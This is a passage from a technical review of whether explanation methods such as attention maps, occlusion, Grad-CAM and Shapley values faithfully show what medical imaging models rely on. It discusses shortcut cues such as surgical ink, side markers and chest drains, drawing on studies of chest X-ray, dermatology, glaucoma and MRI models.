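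| Model | Rank correlation of attention with occlusion | Share of occlusion map in box | Share of attention in box |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B, original | −0.098 | 0.148 | 0.087 |
| MedGemma-4B, five layers fine-tuned | −0.050 | 0.147 | 0.085 |
| MedGemma-4B, all layers fine-tuned | −0.168 | 0.180 | 0.091 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (64 patches) | −0.117 | 0.031 | 0.198 |
| LLaVA-RAD-7B | +0.137 | 0.005 | 0.066 |

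The correlations for MedGemma and Qwen3-VL are negative but very weak, although their confidence intervals exclude zero. A correlation of −0.098 means that one ranking accounts for about 1% of the variation in the other, and a correlation that small could easily occur by chance in a single image with 256 patches. On VinDr-CXR, a collection from hospitals in Vietnam, the MedGemma correlations were slightly positive, between 0.05 and 0.06. Attention therefore gives almost no information about which patches matter, which makes an attention heatmap a poor explanation for a hospital to show a doctor. The results are too weak and inconsistent to conclude that attention is higher on the patches that matter less.

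The occlusion map in the table separates patches that push the margin up from patches that push it down, while attention is always positive and may go to both. This difference could make the comparison unfair to attention, but when Sadanandan and Behzadan used only the size of each change, the correlation for the original MedGemma fell further, to −0.263. Integrated Gradients, which explains a particular answer, did no better at −0.276.

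RISE covers many random parts of an image at once, repeats this hundreds of times and averages the outputs. Its map had a correlation of only about 0.01 with the patch-by-patch map, which is surprising because both methods work by covering parts of the image. The team attributes this to the models barely responding to random masking. If so, covering a single patch may also have little effect, and the patch-by-patch map is a less reliable standard than the team assumes.

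LLaVA-RAD has the only positive correlation between attention and occlusion in the table, but it means little because the model's occlusion map shows almost no effect from hiding any region. The audit cites companion work in which 99.1% of the model's answers stayed the same without the image. In *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026), also by Sadanandan and Behzadan, the model answered "yes" to 89.6% of PadChest questions.

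Removing the whole image is the crudest occlusion test and probably the first to run. In *PSF-Med* (2026), Sadanandan and Behzadan replaced the X-ray with a blank image. On one set of questions, 66.4% of MedGemma-4B's answers stayed the same, as did 85.0% of the larger MedGemma-27B's. These figures overstate how often the models ignore the image, because the questions have only two possible answers. A model that reads every X-ray carefully but answers "no" when the image is blank will give the same answer both times for every patient without the finding. A rate of 99.1%, though, would leave very little room for the image to affect the answers.

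### A poor match can hide real dependence

The last two columns of the table, however, suggest that the original MedGemma's answers depended on the clinical region more than its attention map indicated. 14.8% of its occlusion map lies in the radiologist's box, compared with 8.7% of its attention, and the boxes are the same for both maps. The gap is wider for the version with all layers fine-tuned, and the occlusion share also exceeded the attention share on the Vietnamese X-rays. If the attention map misses a lesion, a radiologist could well be wrong to conclude that the lesion did not affect the model's answer.

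Qwen3-VL shows the opposite error. Almost 20% of its attention but only 3% of its occlusion map falls in the box, so on attention alone it would have ranked as the model that agrees best with radiologists. Both figures are rougher because its grid had only 64 patches.

CheXagent, a VLM built for chest X-rays, does not expose the attention needed for a heatmap, so Sadanandan and Behzadan tested it without one. They covered the radiologist's whole box, then covered a random region of the same size, and compared the effects on the margin. The difference was 0.568 on VinDr-CXR and 0.038 on PadChest, where the confidence interval includes zero. The model therefore depended on the radiologist's box in VinDr-CXR but showed no clear dependence on it in PadChest.

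The audit attributes this to annotation style, suggesting that CheXagent is grounded where the boxes match the style it learned. That may be right, but the datasets also come from different hospitals and countries, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations. Either way, a developer who had tested only on VinDr-CXR would have reported that the model uses the clinical region, and that claim might not have held at another hospital.

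### Which tests the controls took

If every model fails a test, the test may be flawed. The usual safeguard is a positive control, a model known to use the feature, on which the explanation method should succeed. The audit used two ordinary X-ray classifiers, a DenseNet-121 and a ResNet-50, with Grad-CAM heatmaps. According to one caption, they passed all three of the audit's tests: overlap with boxes on PadChest, overlap with radiologists' outlines on CheXlocalize, and patch occlusion.

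The audit's main finding, the negative correlation between attention and occlusion, has no positive control. Both classifiers were tested on CheXlocalize, and the DenseNet also had an insertion test, but the audit reports no patch-occlusion or PadChest box result for either. It is therefore unknown whether a good heatmap of a good classifier would correlate with a map made by covering 256 patches one by one.

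The classifiers used as controls also did less well than the audit's summary implies. On CheXlocalize, both classifiers convincingly beat a shuffled control, but so did some of the VLM heatmaps. One classifier's Grad-CAM peaked inside the outline in 37.5% of cases, while MedGemma's best attention-based maps reached 44–51%. On the insertion test, the DenseNet scored 0.690, against 0.666 for a random order. Sadanandan and Behzadan call this difference of 0.024 a real effect, but they call the VLMs' differences, which also reached 0.024, uniformly small.

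Calling these classifiers positive controls is also questionable, because training on chest X-rays does not establish that they use the regions radiologists outline. A proper control would be a model already confirmed by other means to depend on those regions.

### The objection that hiding creates strange images

A covered patch is unfamiliar to the model and can also look like a finding. Healthy lung is dark on an X-ray, and fluid or infection makes it paler, so a grey square over healthy lung may look like disease to the model, and a black square over fluid may look like air.

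Many researchers use a gentler fill by blurring the region, and *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025) argues that blurred images stay closer to the natural images a model has learned from. *FRInGe* (2026) replaces each pixel with the average of a surrounding window about a tenth as wide as the image, or 23 pixels for an image 224 pixels across. This removes a small nodule, but an enlarged heart still looks enlarged, so blurring can understate how much a model depends on large findings.

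Another reply is to repeat the test with several fills and check whether the result holds. CheXagent's dependence on the box in VinDr-CXR rose from 0.568 with grey to 0.692 with blur, so the grey square did not produce it. The audit also reports that no fill made MedGemma's correlation on PadChest positive. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) uses two fills in its score, black for deletion and blurred for insertion.

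A study of breast MRI shows most clearly how much the fill matters. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) trained a transformer to classify scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They ran deletion tests on 116 scans, removing another 5% of the image at each step, and compared four ways of removing a patch. Two filled the patch with black or white, using values far outside the range of any test scan. The third used the scan's own darkest value. The fourth, attention masking, needs no fill because it stops the transformer from using the selected patches. The table gives the deletion scores for a random order and three of the methods, and lower scores are better.

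| Order of removal | Black | Darkest value in scan | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, Grad-CAM beats a random order by 0.008, and HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, does slightly worse than random. With attention masking, Grad-CAM beats random by 0.176. The gap is so much smaller with black patches probably because a few extreme patches disrupt the model wherever they are, so its confidence collapses in any order. A researcher who used only black patches would conclude that none of the heatmaps reflected anything about the model.

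In Poolpol and colleagues' table, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout are the top two methods under all four fills, and the differences between them are well within the margins of error. The fill does change how far a faithful heatmap stands out from a random one, but that is a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the fill. Filling with the darkest value in the scan separates Grad-CAM from random almost as well as attention masking does, so an experimenter without access to a transformer's internals can still run a reasonable test.

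The study also found that some comparisons between heatmaps are unfair. Grad-CAM explains a particular diagnosis, while an attention map is the same for every diagnosis. A deletion test tracks the model's confidence in one diagnosis, so it favours Grad-CAM. When the team averaged Grad-CAM over all three classes, its deletion score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the 0.512 for a random order. The breast-MRI model was right on only 57% of test scans, so the exact figures may differ for stronger models.

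Attention masking works only for transformers, and a transformer that wasn't trained on images with gaps may still behave oddly. Poolpol and colleagues mention an older alternative, which is to remove the highlighted pixels and train a new model on the altered images. The new model has been trained on images with gaps, but it isn't the model that produced the original heatmap.

Even with a well-chosen fill, insertion and deletion measure only the model's output, as *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) points out. They do not check whether the model reached its answer on the altered image by the same internal route as on the original. Restoring a few patches might bring back the diagnosis even though the model normally reaches it another way.

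### Building a test set from answers that depend on the box

Most of these tests compare one imperfect map with another. In *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead collected cases in which they had checked that the answer depended on the expert's box. They asked six VLMs questions of the form "Is there evidence of [finding] in the image?" and kept a case only if the model answered correctly, changed its answer when image-editing software removed the finding from the box, and gave the same answer when the software edited everything outside the box.

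MedGemma-4B answered 58% of the questions from one dataset correctly, and about a third of those answers passed both editing checks. Gemma3-4B, the general-purpose model of the same size, answered 85% correctly, but only one in 28 of those answers passed. Every question asked about a finding that was present, so a model that tends to answer "yes" would score well without making much use of the image, and its answers would rarely change when the image was edited. Failing the checks doesn't prove that a model ignored the region the expert marked, since the editing software may have left traces of the finding there. But a correct answer was poor evidence that the model had used that region.

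The team then tested 11 existing explanation methods on the 1,880 surviving cases in which models answered without written reasoning. They scored each method by the overlap (IoU) between its highlighted region and the box. On the dataset with the largest boxes, the best method, an attention map weighted by gradients, scored 39%. Its highlighted region covered 99.9% of the box area, but only 39% of that region was inside a box. It had probably highlighted nearly the whole image.

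Ordinary occlusion, with small black patches, scored 22%. The regions it picked had 60% of their area inside the box but covered only 37% of the box. The score was low partly because the scoring rule kept only the top tenth of each map's non-zero values. Choosing a better threshold for each model raised occlusion's average score over three datasets from 20% to 26%.

Xiong and colleagues propose their own method, MedFocus, which covers whole anatomical regions instead of small patches. Software locates 11 structures, including each lung and the outline of the heart. MedFocus blacks out a box around each structure, and around four left-right pairs, and measures how far the probability of the original answer falls. It reports the region with the largest fall, or the whole image if no fall is large enough. Covering a whole lung at once avoids the problem of the fluid in 12 patches. MedFocus averaged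 38%.

Some of MedFocus's lead may come from the similarity between its regions and the expert boxes used to score it. It takes its list of structures from ImaGenome, one of the three datasets, where the expert boxes follow the same anatomical regions. On ImaGenome it scored 54%, 15 points above the next best method. MedFocus can point to the correct lung but not to a nodule inside it, and on VinDr-CXR, where the boxes are much smaller, it scored 14.9%, compared with 13.6% for ordinary occlusion.

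MedFocus hides regions with black, the fill that failed in the breast-MRI study, and it did better with black boxes than with realistic edits that replaced the region with healthy tissue. The two results are compatible because black is an ordinary value in an X-ray, whereas the black used in the MRI study was far outside the normal range, and because one large box disturbs an image differently from scattered patches.

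To check that the black box itself wasn't causing the effect, Xiong and colleagues also blacked out a box of the same size elsewhere in the image. The average probability of the original answer was 0.22 with the selected region covered and 0.57 with the control region covered. This difference is weaker evidence than it seems, because MedFocus tries 15 regions and selects the one whose removal lowers the probability most. The largest of 15 falls will usually be bigger than the fall from a single box placed elsewhere, even if all the differences are noise. A fairer test would compare it with the largest fall from 15 randomly placed boxes of matching sizes, or would choose the region with one type of fill and measure the effect with another.

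## Can a model look at the right place and use the wrong cue?

Blacking out a lung can show that a model's answer depends on it, but it removes everything in the lung at once. Suppose a faithful heatmap for pneumothorax highlights the upper left lung. The model may be responding to the dark gap where air has collected, which is what a radiologist looks for, or to a chest tube, which doctors insert to drain the air, usually after they have diagnosed the pneumothorax. It could also be using the fine texture of the lung, or the sharpening that one hospital's software applies to its X-rays. Four models, each relying on a different one of these cues, could produce nearly identical heatmaps and do equally well on a deletion test.

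To find out which property a model relies on, an experimenter has to change one and leave the rest alone. Suppose a model is 90% confident of pneumothorax, and blacking out the upper left lung lowers its confidence to 10% (these numbers are invented). If erasing only the chest tube lowers it to 15%, the model relies almost entirely on the tube, even though the heatmap highlighted the right location.

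### Ink beside a mole

Surgeons often mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before cutting it out. Winkler and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, tested how this ink affects a melanoma classifier already approved as a medical device in Europe. They photographed 130 skin lesions with and without ink, and also cropped the pictures to remove the ink. Specificity is the share of benign moles that the classifier correctly called benign, so lower specificity means more false alarms.

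| Images | Melanomas detected (of 23) | Specificity | False alarms (of 107 benign moles) | Area under ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 | 84.1% | 17 | 0.969 |
| With ink | 23 | 45.8% | 58 | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 23 | 97.2% | 3 | 0.993 |

The lesions were the same, so the ink accounts for the 41 extra false alarms. Gradient heatmaps also highlighted the ink. Winkler and colleagues suggest that ink appeared mostly beside melanomas in the training images, which would have let the model use it as a sign of melanoma.

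The classifier still used the lesion, though. The area under the ROC curve measures how well the scores rank melanomas above benign moles, and it fell only slightly. The ink pushed many benign moles over the cut-off, but most melanomas still scored higher than most moles. A heatmap that highlighted only the lesion would have shown a cue the classifier used, but it would have missed the ink that caused these false positives.

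The cropped pictures also produced far fewer false alarms than the pictures without ink. Something in the surrounding skin, or the size of the lesion in the frame, probably affected the scores too, but the cause can't be identified from this experiment.

This result is seven years old and concerns one version of one product. Later researchers knew about the risk but did not always remove the ink. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* (2021) kept pictures with surgical markings because every lesion in its data needed surgery and none was benign. It acknowledged that surgeons might outline thick melanomas more often. Invasive melanomas tend to be thicker, so the network could have used the markings as a cue to separate them from melanomas still confined to the skin's top layer, which was its task.

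### What heatmaps revealed about COVID-19 classifiers

Early in the pandemic, several teams reported networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with very high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained similar networks on similar data. Their 408 COVID-19 X-rays came from figures in scientific papers and other online sources, while the 112,120 negative X-rays came from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sets of images therefore predicted the diagnosis.

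The networks lost half their performance on X-rays from Spain, and simpler networks did no better. The drop remained when the team counted a Spanish patient as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 on the X-ray.

The team drew heatmaps with Expected Gradients, a variant of Integrated Gradients that compares each X-ray with many others instead of a single blank image. Some heatmaps highlighted the lungs, and many highlighted the edges of the image or the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. On one COVID-19 X-ray, the only highlighted region was the diaphragm, which radiologists do not routinely use to assess the disease.

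DeGrave and colleagues then edited the X-rays to test these suspicions. When they swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, the negative patient's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold and the positive patient's fell by a factor of about 280. They also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four of those swaps raised the negative patient's odds more than the marker swap did, and none lowered the positive patient's odds more. Moving the shoulders of a negative X-ray to the top corners, where they tended to appear in the COVID-19 images, raised the predicted odds about 700-fold.

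A million-fold change is less extreme than it sounds, because it can mean going from one in a million to even odds. These figures also come from individual examples, so they show that the networks could depend heavily on a marker, but not how often a marker decided the diagnosis.

The heatmaps were useful here because they led the team to the shoulders, a shortcut few people would have thought to test. DeGrave and colleagues also described this family of methods as provably guaranteed to highlight important pixels and no others, but Bilodeau and colleagues later proved that such guarantees are much weaker than they sound. The edits are therefore stronger evidence than the heatmaps.

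The heatmaps didn't show which features inside the lungs the networks used. The team therefore trained other networks to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones, and positive ones into negative ones. These networks changed how pale the lungs were, but they also changed the side markers and the image borders. The classifiers reliably classified the altered X-rays as the opposite class. Because the changes were made together, this doesn't show whether paler lungs alone would have changed the classification.

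DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19. When the paper appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, their department, the Allen School (2021), announced that the models "ignored clinically significant indicators", which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

Even the performance that remained in Spain may have depended partly on shortcuts. On images from new hospitals, networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction in which the X-rays passed through the body. If COVID-19 was more common in one sex, a classifier could use that difference in both places. A patient's sex has no single location on an X-ray for a heatmap to highlight.

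### Shortcuts inside the lungs

An obvious remedy for models that rely on markers and shoulders is to remove everything outside the lungs from the image. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* describes a system by Bassi and Attux that segmented the lungs before classifying the X-ray. Its heatmaps matched areas that radiologists consider important for COVID-19, yet Bassi and Attux still found signs of dataset bias. After segmentation, a heatmap can hardly highlight anything outside the lungs, so agreement improves whether or not the model has learned the disease.

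Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, looked for shortcuts that remain after such a crop. They randomly split 46,894 X-rays with no abnormal findings into two halves and altered the sharpness of one half. A network then learned to tell the halves apart. Because neither half showed disease, the network could learn only the difference in sharpness. They trained a second network on contrast in the same way.

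Neither network had been trained on labelled COVID-19 cases. The researchers first tested both on COVID-19 data from Henry Ford Health, where positive and negative X-rays came from the same hospitals and months. The networks could barely separate the two groups, as expected if COVID-19 does not look like a change in sharpness or contrast. On COVIDx, a public dataset compiled from several sources, the sharpness network separated COVID-19 patients from the others with an area under the ROC curve of 0.84, and the contrast network did so with 0.81.

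Zhang and colleagues also trained an ordinary COVID-19 classifier on each dataset. The COVIDx classifier scored a perfect 1.00 on its own test images and 0.57 to 0.61 on three other collections. The Henry Ford classifier scored 0.78 on its own images and 0.75 to 0.79 on the same three collections. These results show that the shortcut was available and that something the COVIDx classifier learned did not transfer. They don't prove that it used sharpness, because the COVIDx sources may differ in other ways too.

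Sharpness is an especially difficult shortcut to detect with a heatmap. It affects the whole image but is most visible at edges, including the edges of lesions. A faithful heatmap could therefore highlight the border of a patch of pneumonia because the model is using its sharpness. A shortcut beside a lesion can also be hard to detect. Grad-CAM's grid is coarse, so an ink line and the mole next to it may fall in the same cell and appear as one red blob. In both cases the heatmap matches what the doctor expects, so the doctor has no reason to investigate further.

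### Planting a shortcut to see who finds it

For most real models, nobody knows every shortcut, so it is hard to tell how many the heatmaps missed. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, solved this by planting shortcuts themselves. They trained networks on hand X-rays to estimate bone age, on knee X-rays, and on photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a pair of stripes or a blurred background to the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

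They then confirmed that each network used its shortcut, which makes these networks proper positive controls. They added the shortcut to images that the network had put in other classes and counted how many moved to the class paired with that shortcut. Networks with a rate above 85% counted as shortcut models, and those below 10% for every shortcut counted as clean.

The team measured how similar pairs of heatmaps looked. A score of 0.2 to 0.4 means weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 means moderate, and above 0.75 means high. The ideal heatmap for a shortcut model highlights only the tag. The table gives the results for the tag on hand X-rays.

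| Heatmaps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut model on tagged image, and ideal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Clean model on tagged image, and ideal | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Shortcut model and clean model, both on untagged image | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The first row supports the defenders of heatmaps, since all four methods picked out the tag fairly well when the image contained it and the model used it. The second row is worrying because the methods also highlighted the tag for models that barely responded to it. For plain gradients, the difference between the two kinds of model was only 0.09.

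The third row represents a user who doesn't know about the tag and has only untagged images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps did not reveal the shortcut. By their scale, however, three of the four methods produced heatmaps that were only weakly similar for the two models. This difference may mean little, because two clean models trained separately might differ as much. A hospital with one model would also have no clean model to compare it with, and no heatmap can highlight a tag that isn't in the image.

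*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts, and proposes a score for comparing how well different kinds of explanation do this. But Adebayo and colleagues found that all four heatmap methods performed poorly on the blurred-background shortcut, even when the blur was present.

They also tested whether people could use the explanations. They asked 200 participants to rate how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model. Among those who had not been warned about shortcuts, the median rating for shortcut models was 4 without an explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad heatmaps. The heatmaps made people more doubtful but did not lead them to reject the models.

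The SmoothGrad rating stayed at 3 when participants were warned in advance. Only TCAV, which measures how strongly a user-named concept affects the output, lowered the median to 2, and only among warned participants. Radiologists might do better on X-rays than these participants did on dogs, but they would still have to suspect a particular cue before they could test for it.

### When a highlighted region counts against a model

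Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, give the usual argument for explanations, that they let physicians detect reliance on artifacts or institutional biases. Explanations did this in the COVID-19 study, where the shortcuts were visible, lay away from the lungs and appeared in the images inspected, and the inspectors were looking for them. The untagged images in Adebayo and colleagues' study did not contain the shortcut. The two studies are therefore compatible, and together they suggest that heatmaps are useful for finding some shortcuts but poor at ruling them out.

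If a model depends on a pen mark at all, it is using the wrong cue, because no property of the mark is a sign of melanoma. But a lesion has both clinical features and possible shortcuts, so a model that depends on the lesion could be using either or both.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an explanation method highlights the ink for 70% of models that use the ink and 5% of those that don't. Seeing the ink highlighted then multiplies the odds that a model uses it by 14. If the method also highlights the lesion for 90% of models that use clinical features and 60% of those that rely only on shortcuts, seeing the lesion highlighted multiplies the odds that a model uses clinical features by only 1.5.

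The asymmetry depends on the explanation method being faithful to the model. If the method also highlighted the ink for half of the models that ignore it, the factor of 14 would fall to 1.4. The false alarms Adebayo and colleagues reported show that this is possible, so a developer who sees a highlighted pen mark should erase it and run the model again before concluding that the model relies on it.

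A region outside the expected anatomy can also contain useful information. A ruler beside a mole shows the mole's size, which matters to dermatologists. The location of a cue does not determine whether it is causal or merely correlated with the disease.

### The same regions on new patients

Glaucoma damages the optic nerve, and doctors look for thinning around the rim of the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. The thinning usually starts in the lower and upper parts of the disc's temporal side (nearer the temple). Sigut, Fumero and colleagues (2023), in *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, trained 20 networks to detect glaucoma in photographs of the disc. They divided each photograph into six disc sectors and a background, and recorded which region contained the most of each heatmap's strongest pixels.

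The table shows the share of heatmaps in which each region ranked first, for photographs that the networks classed as glaucoma. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on eyes with glaucoma and healthy eyes, so guessing would score about 0.5.

| Test photographs | Temporal | Lower temporal | Both together | Background | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team's own | 23.1% | 17.2% | 40.3% | 16.6% | 0.87–0.97 |
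| REFUGE | 21.9% | 14.4% | 36.3% | 23.9% | 0.81–0.89 |
| DRISHTI-GS1 | 26.4% | 12.9% | 39.4% | 14.6% | 0.77–0.85 |
| G1020 | 25.1% | 10.9% | 36.1% | 28.2% | 0.49–0.53 |

Sigut and colleagues found that the temporal and lower temporal sectors ranked first and second on their own photographs, which they count as approximate agreement with medical criteria. On the other three datasets, the lower temporal sector dropped to fourth, and they report that the agreement disappeared. They suggest that agreement may depend on how well a network generalises.

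The shares support a weaker conclusion. The two sectors' combined share fell only slightly, from 40% to between 36% and 39%, and even 40% was not much agreement. The upper temporal sector, which doctors also check early, ranked fifth of seven even on the team's own photographs. Larger sectors also have a better chance of ranking first, and the study doesn't correct for sector size.

On G1020, the networks performed no better than chance, yet their heatmaps still favoured the two temporal sectors in 36% of cases. Either the networks relied on the same places but used cues that no longer distinguished glaucoma, or the heatmaps had never accurately shown what the networks relied on.

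The training data may have contained such a cue. Of the 254 photographs from the team's hospital, 75% showed glaucoma, compared with 35% of the 485 from a public collection. A rule that called every hospital photograph glaucoma and every public one healthy would be right 68% of the time. Sigut and colleagues didn't test whether the networks could tell the two sources apart. They also note that the background may contain real signs of glaucoma, such as changes in the retina's nerve fibres, so its high rank does not prove that the networks used a shortcut.

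### The same answers from different regions

If a model had to use the clinical features to be highly accurate, explanations of accurate models should highlight similar regions. Poudel and Veksler (2026), in *Trusting Right Predictions for Wrong Reasons*, tested three different networks on CT scans for lung cancer. The networks classified 94% to 99% of test scans correctly, and their predicted probabilities correlated at about 0.99. The team explained each prediction with LIME, which divides an image into regions, hides random combinations of them and fits a simple model to the resulting changes in output. The networks' LIME explanations correlated at only 0.22 to 0.25.

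Poudel and Veksler's results don't establish their conclusion that the networks reached the same diagnoses through fundamentally different visual reasoning. LIME relies on random sampling, so two runs on the same network can differ, and the study doesn't report by how much. A tumour may also offer several equally useful cues, since images can contain redundant information, as Sigut and colleagues point out. Still, the low correlations mean that a team could train three equally accurate networks and publish only the one whose heatmaps match the radiologist's view.

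In the scans that the networks got wrong, the highlighted regions lay mostly outside the lungs. The accuracies imply only about a dozen errors across all three networks, so this pattern needs a larger test, but it is consistent with treating such heatmaps as warnings. Poudel and Veksler recommend checking heatmaps against anatomical boundaries before clinical use. This could catch a network that depends on the chest wall, but would miss one that depends on how sharp the scanner makes the lungs look.

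## Can agreement tell a causal cue from a correlated one?

When a model depends on a chest tube or on how sharp an X-ray looks, critics often object that the cue is only correlated with the disease, not causal. "Causal" can mean that a feature causes the model's output, so that changing the feature alone would change the output, or that it causes the disease. A chest tube can cause a network to output "pneumothorax", but doctors insert the tube because the lung has already collapsed. Smoking causes lung cancer, but it can't affect a model's output if the input contains no trace of the patient's smoking history.

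An attribution can at best show how the inputs affect the model's output. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) treat a program's inputs as causes of its output and explicitly make no claim about how the features relate to one another in the real world.

Requiring a cue to cause the disease would rule out most of what doctors look at, because clinical signs are mostly effects of disease. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) test the direction of causation by imagining that the image is edited and asking whether the label could have come out differently. Editing a photo of a skin lesion would not change the biopsy result, so the cancer causes the lesion's appearance. It could change a dermatologist's label of "suspicious", because the dermatologist chose that label by looking at the picture. *No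 Fair Lunch* (2023) also treats the abnormal structures in a scan as effects of the disease, and separates them from features that reveal which group a patient belongs to.

In judging a diagnostic model, a cue counts as causal if its link to the disease holds when the hospital or treatment changes. A pneumothorax leads to both the dark gap on an X-ray and the chest drain, but only the drain depends on a doctor's decision to treat it.

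### A chest drain at two hospitals

A rule could answer "pneumothorax" (a collapsed lung) whenever an X-ray shows a drain. If 80% of the pneumothorax X-rays at one hospital show a drain, the rule's sensitivity there is 80% (the figures are invented). If another hospital takes its X-rays before treatment, none of them show a drain, and the rule's sensitivity there is zero.

A drain can lie in the air pocket it empties, so the rule's heatmap might match radiologists' outlines at the first hospital without revealing that the rule fails at the second. Even the 80% is of little use, because a doctor has already diagnosed all of those patients.

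Real figures can be close to these. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a DenseNet-121 on a large public set of chest X-rays. A radiologist checked the pneumothorax cases in the test set and found drains in 80% of them. The network's area under the ROC curve was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. The overall figure of 0.87 hid this gap, even though the cases without a drain are the untreated ones that threaten life.

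A network that used only drains would have done no better than chance on the cases without them, so this network also used something else. The two groups of patients may differ in pneumothorax size, so drains may not explain the whole gap.

Networks don't have to fail this way. Oakden-Rayner, Jones and colleagues later tested a more comprehensively trained network, which scored 0.981 for simple pneumothorax and was not meaningfully worse in any of the subgroups they examined. But checking for the problem requires drain labels, which CheXpert, another large public set of chest X-rays, doesn't have. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) therefore trained a separate network to find drains in CheXpert, and discarded every X-ray on which that network's prediction was uncertain. The network scored 0.84 on a test set of only 60 images.

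### Two Shapley values for one model

Patient records look like an easier case than images because a variable in a table has a name and a clinician can say whether it matters.

A single variable can contain more than one cue. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a model trained to predict deaths from pneumonia. One of its variables was blood urea nitrogen, which can indicate kidney damage when it is high. Most patients had a value of zero, which meant that nobody had measured it or that staff assumed it was normal. The model predicted a lower risk for these patients, probably because doctors tend not to order the test for people who look healthy. A large attribution for this variable could therefore reflect either the patient's kidney function or a doctor's judgment of how healthy the patient looked.

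Correlated variables cause a further problem. Computing a Shapley value requires the model's expected output when only some of a patient's variables are known. Software can fill in the unknown variables from patients who resemble this one on the known variables, which gives conditional values, or from all patients, which gives interventional values.

An example model has two yes/no variables, x₁ for whether the patient is on antibiotics and x₂ for whether the patient has a fever. In the data, half of the patients have both and half have neither, so x₂ always equals x₁. The model outputs x₁ and ignores fever. Janzing and colleagues work through this case with unnamed variables. The table gives the results for a patient who is on antibiotics and has a fever.

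| | Conditional | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
| Expected output, neither variable known | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected output, only antibiotics known | 1 | 1 |
| Expected output, only fever known | 1 | 0.5 |
| Output, both known | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of antibiotics | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value of fever | 0.25 | 0 |

With conditional values, knowing that a patient has a fever raises the expected output to 1, because every patient with a fever is on antibiotics. Whichever variable comes first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each averages 0.25 over the two orders. With interventional values, setting fever to "yes" doesn't change the probability that the patient is on antibiotics, so fever adds nothing in either order.

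A doctor who saw the conditional values would see fever among the model's apparent reasons and might well approve, although the model never uses it. A second model whose output is x₂ would have the same conditional values and give the same answer for every patient in the data. Only the interventional values differ between the two models, and the difference between the models will matter once a hospital gives antibiotics to patients without a fever.

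### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers have disagreed for years about whether SHAP should use conditional or interventional expectations. The paper that introduced SHAP defined it with conditional expectations, then approximated them with interventional ones because they are easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional expectations are the right quantity, and that it is a mistake to try to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional ones more accurately.

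The main objection to interventional values is that they depend on the model's output for patients who don't exist. In the example, the software has to run the model on a patient with a fever and no antibiotics, a combination that never occurs in the data. A neural network's output for such a patient may be arbitrary. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of these methods, Aas, Jullum and Løland defended conditional values for this reason, arguing that interventional values can give implausibly large attributions to highly correlated features.

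Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between interventional and conditional values depends on what the user wants to know. They trained a linear model on 25,535 people in a US health survey to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. The model did not receive body mass index (BMI). The interventional value for BMI was zero, as it should be for a variable outside the model. The conditional values made BMI look important because it correlates with variables the model uses.

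Two further experiments support their view that each version has a use. With a model of loan defaults, they set each applicant's top-ranked variables to the average, one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking. They also simulated a drug response that depended on 40 genes out of 1,000 and fitted a model that tends to pick a few genes from each correlated group. The conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes, which is useful to a biologist who wants every plausible candidate to test and doesn't much care which ones a particular model used.

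*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds serious problems with both interventional and conditional Shapley values. Interventional values require the model's output on unrealistic inputs, and conditional values require a second model of how the variables are related, which may be wrong.

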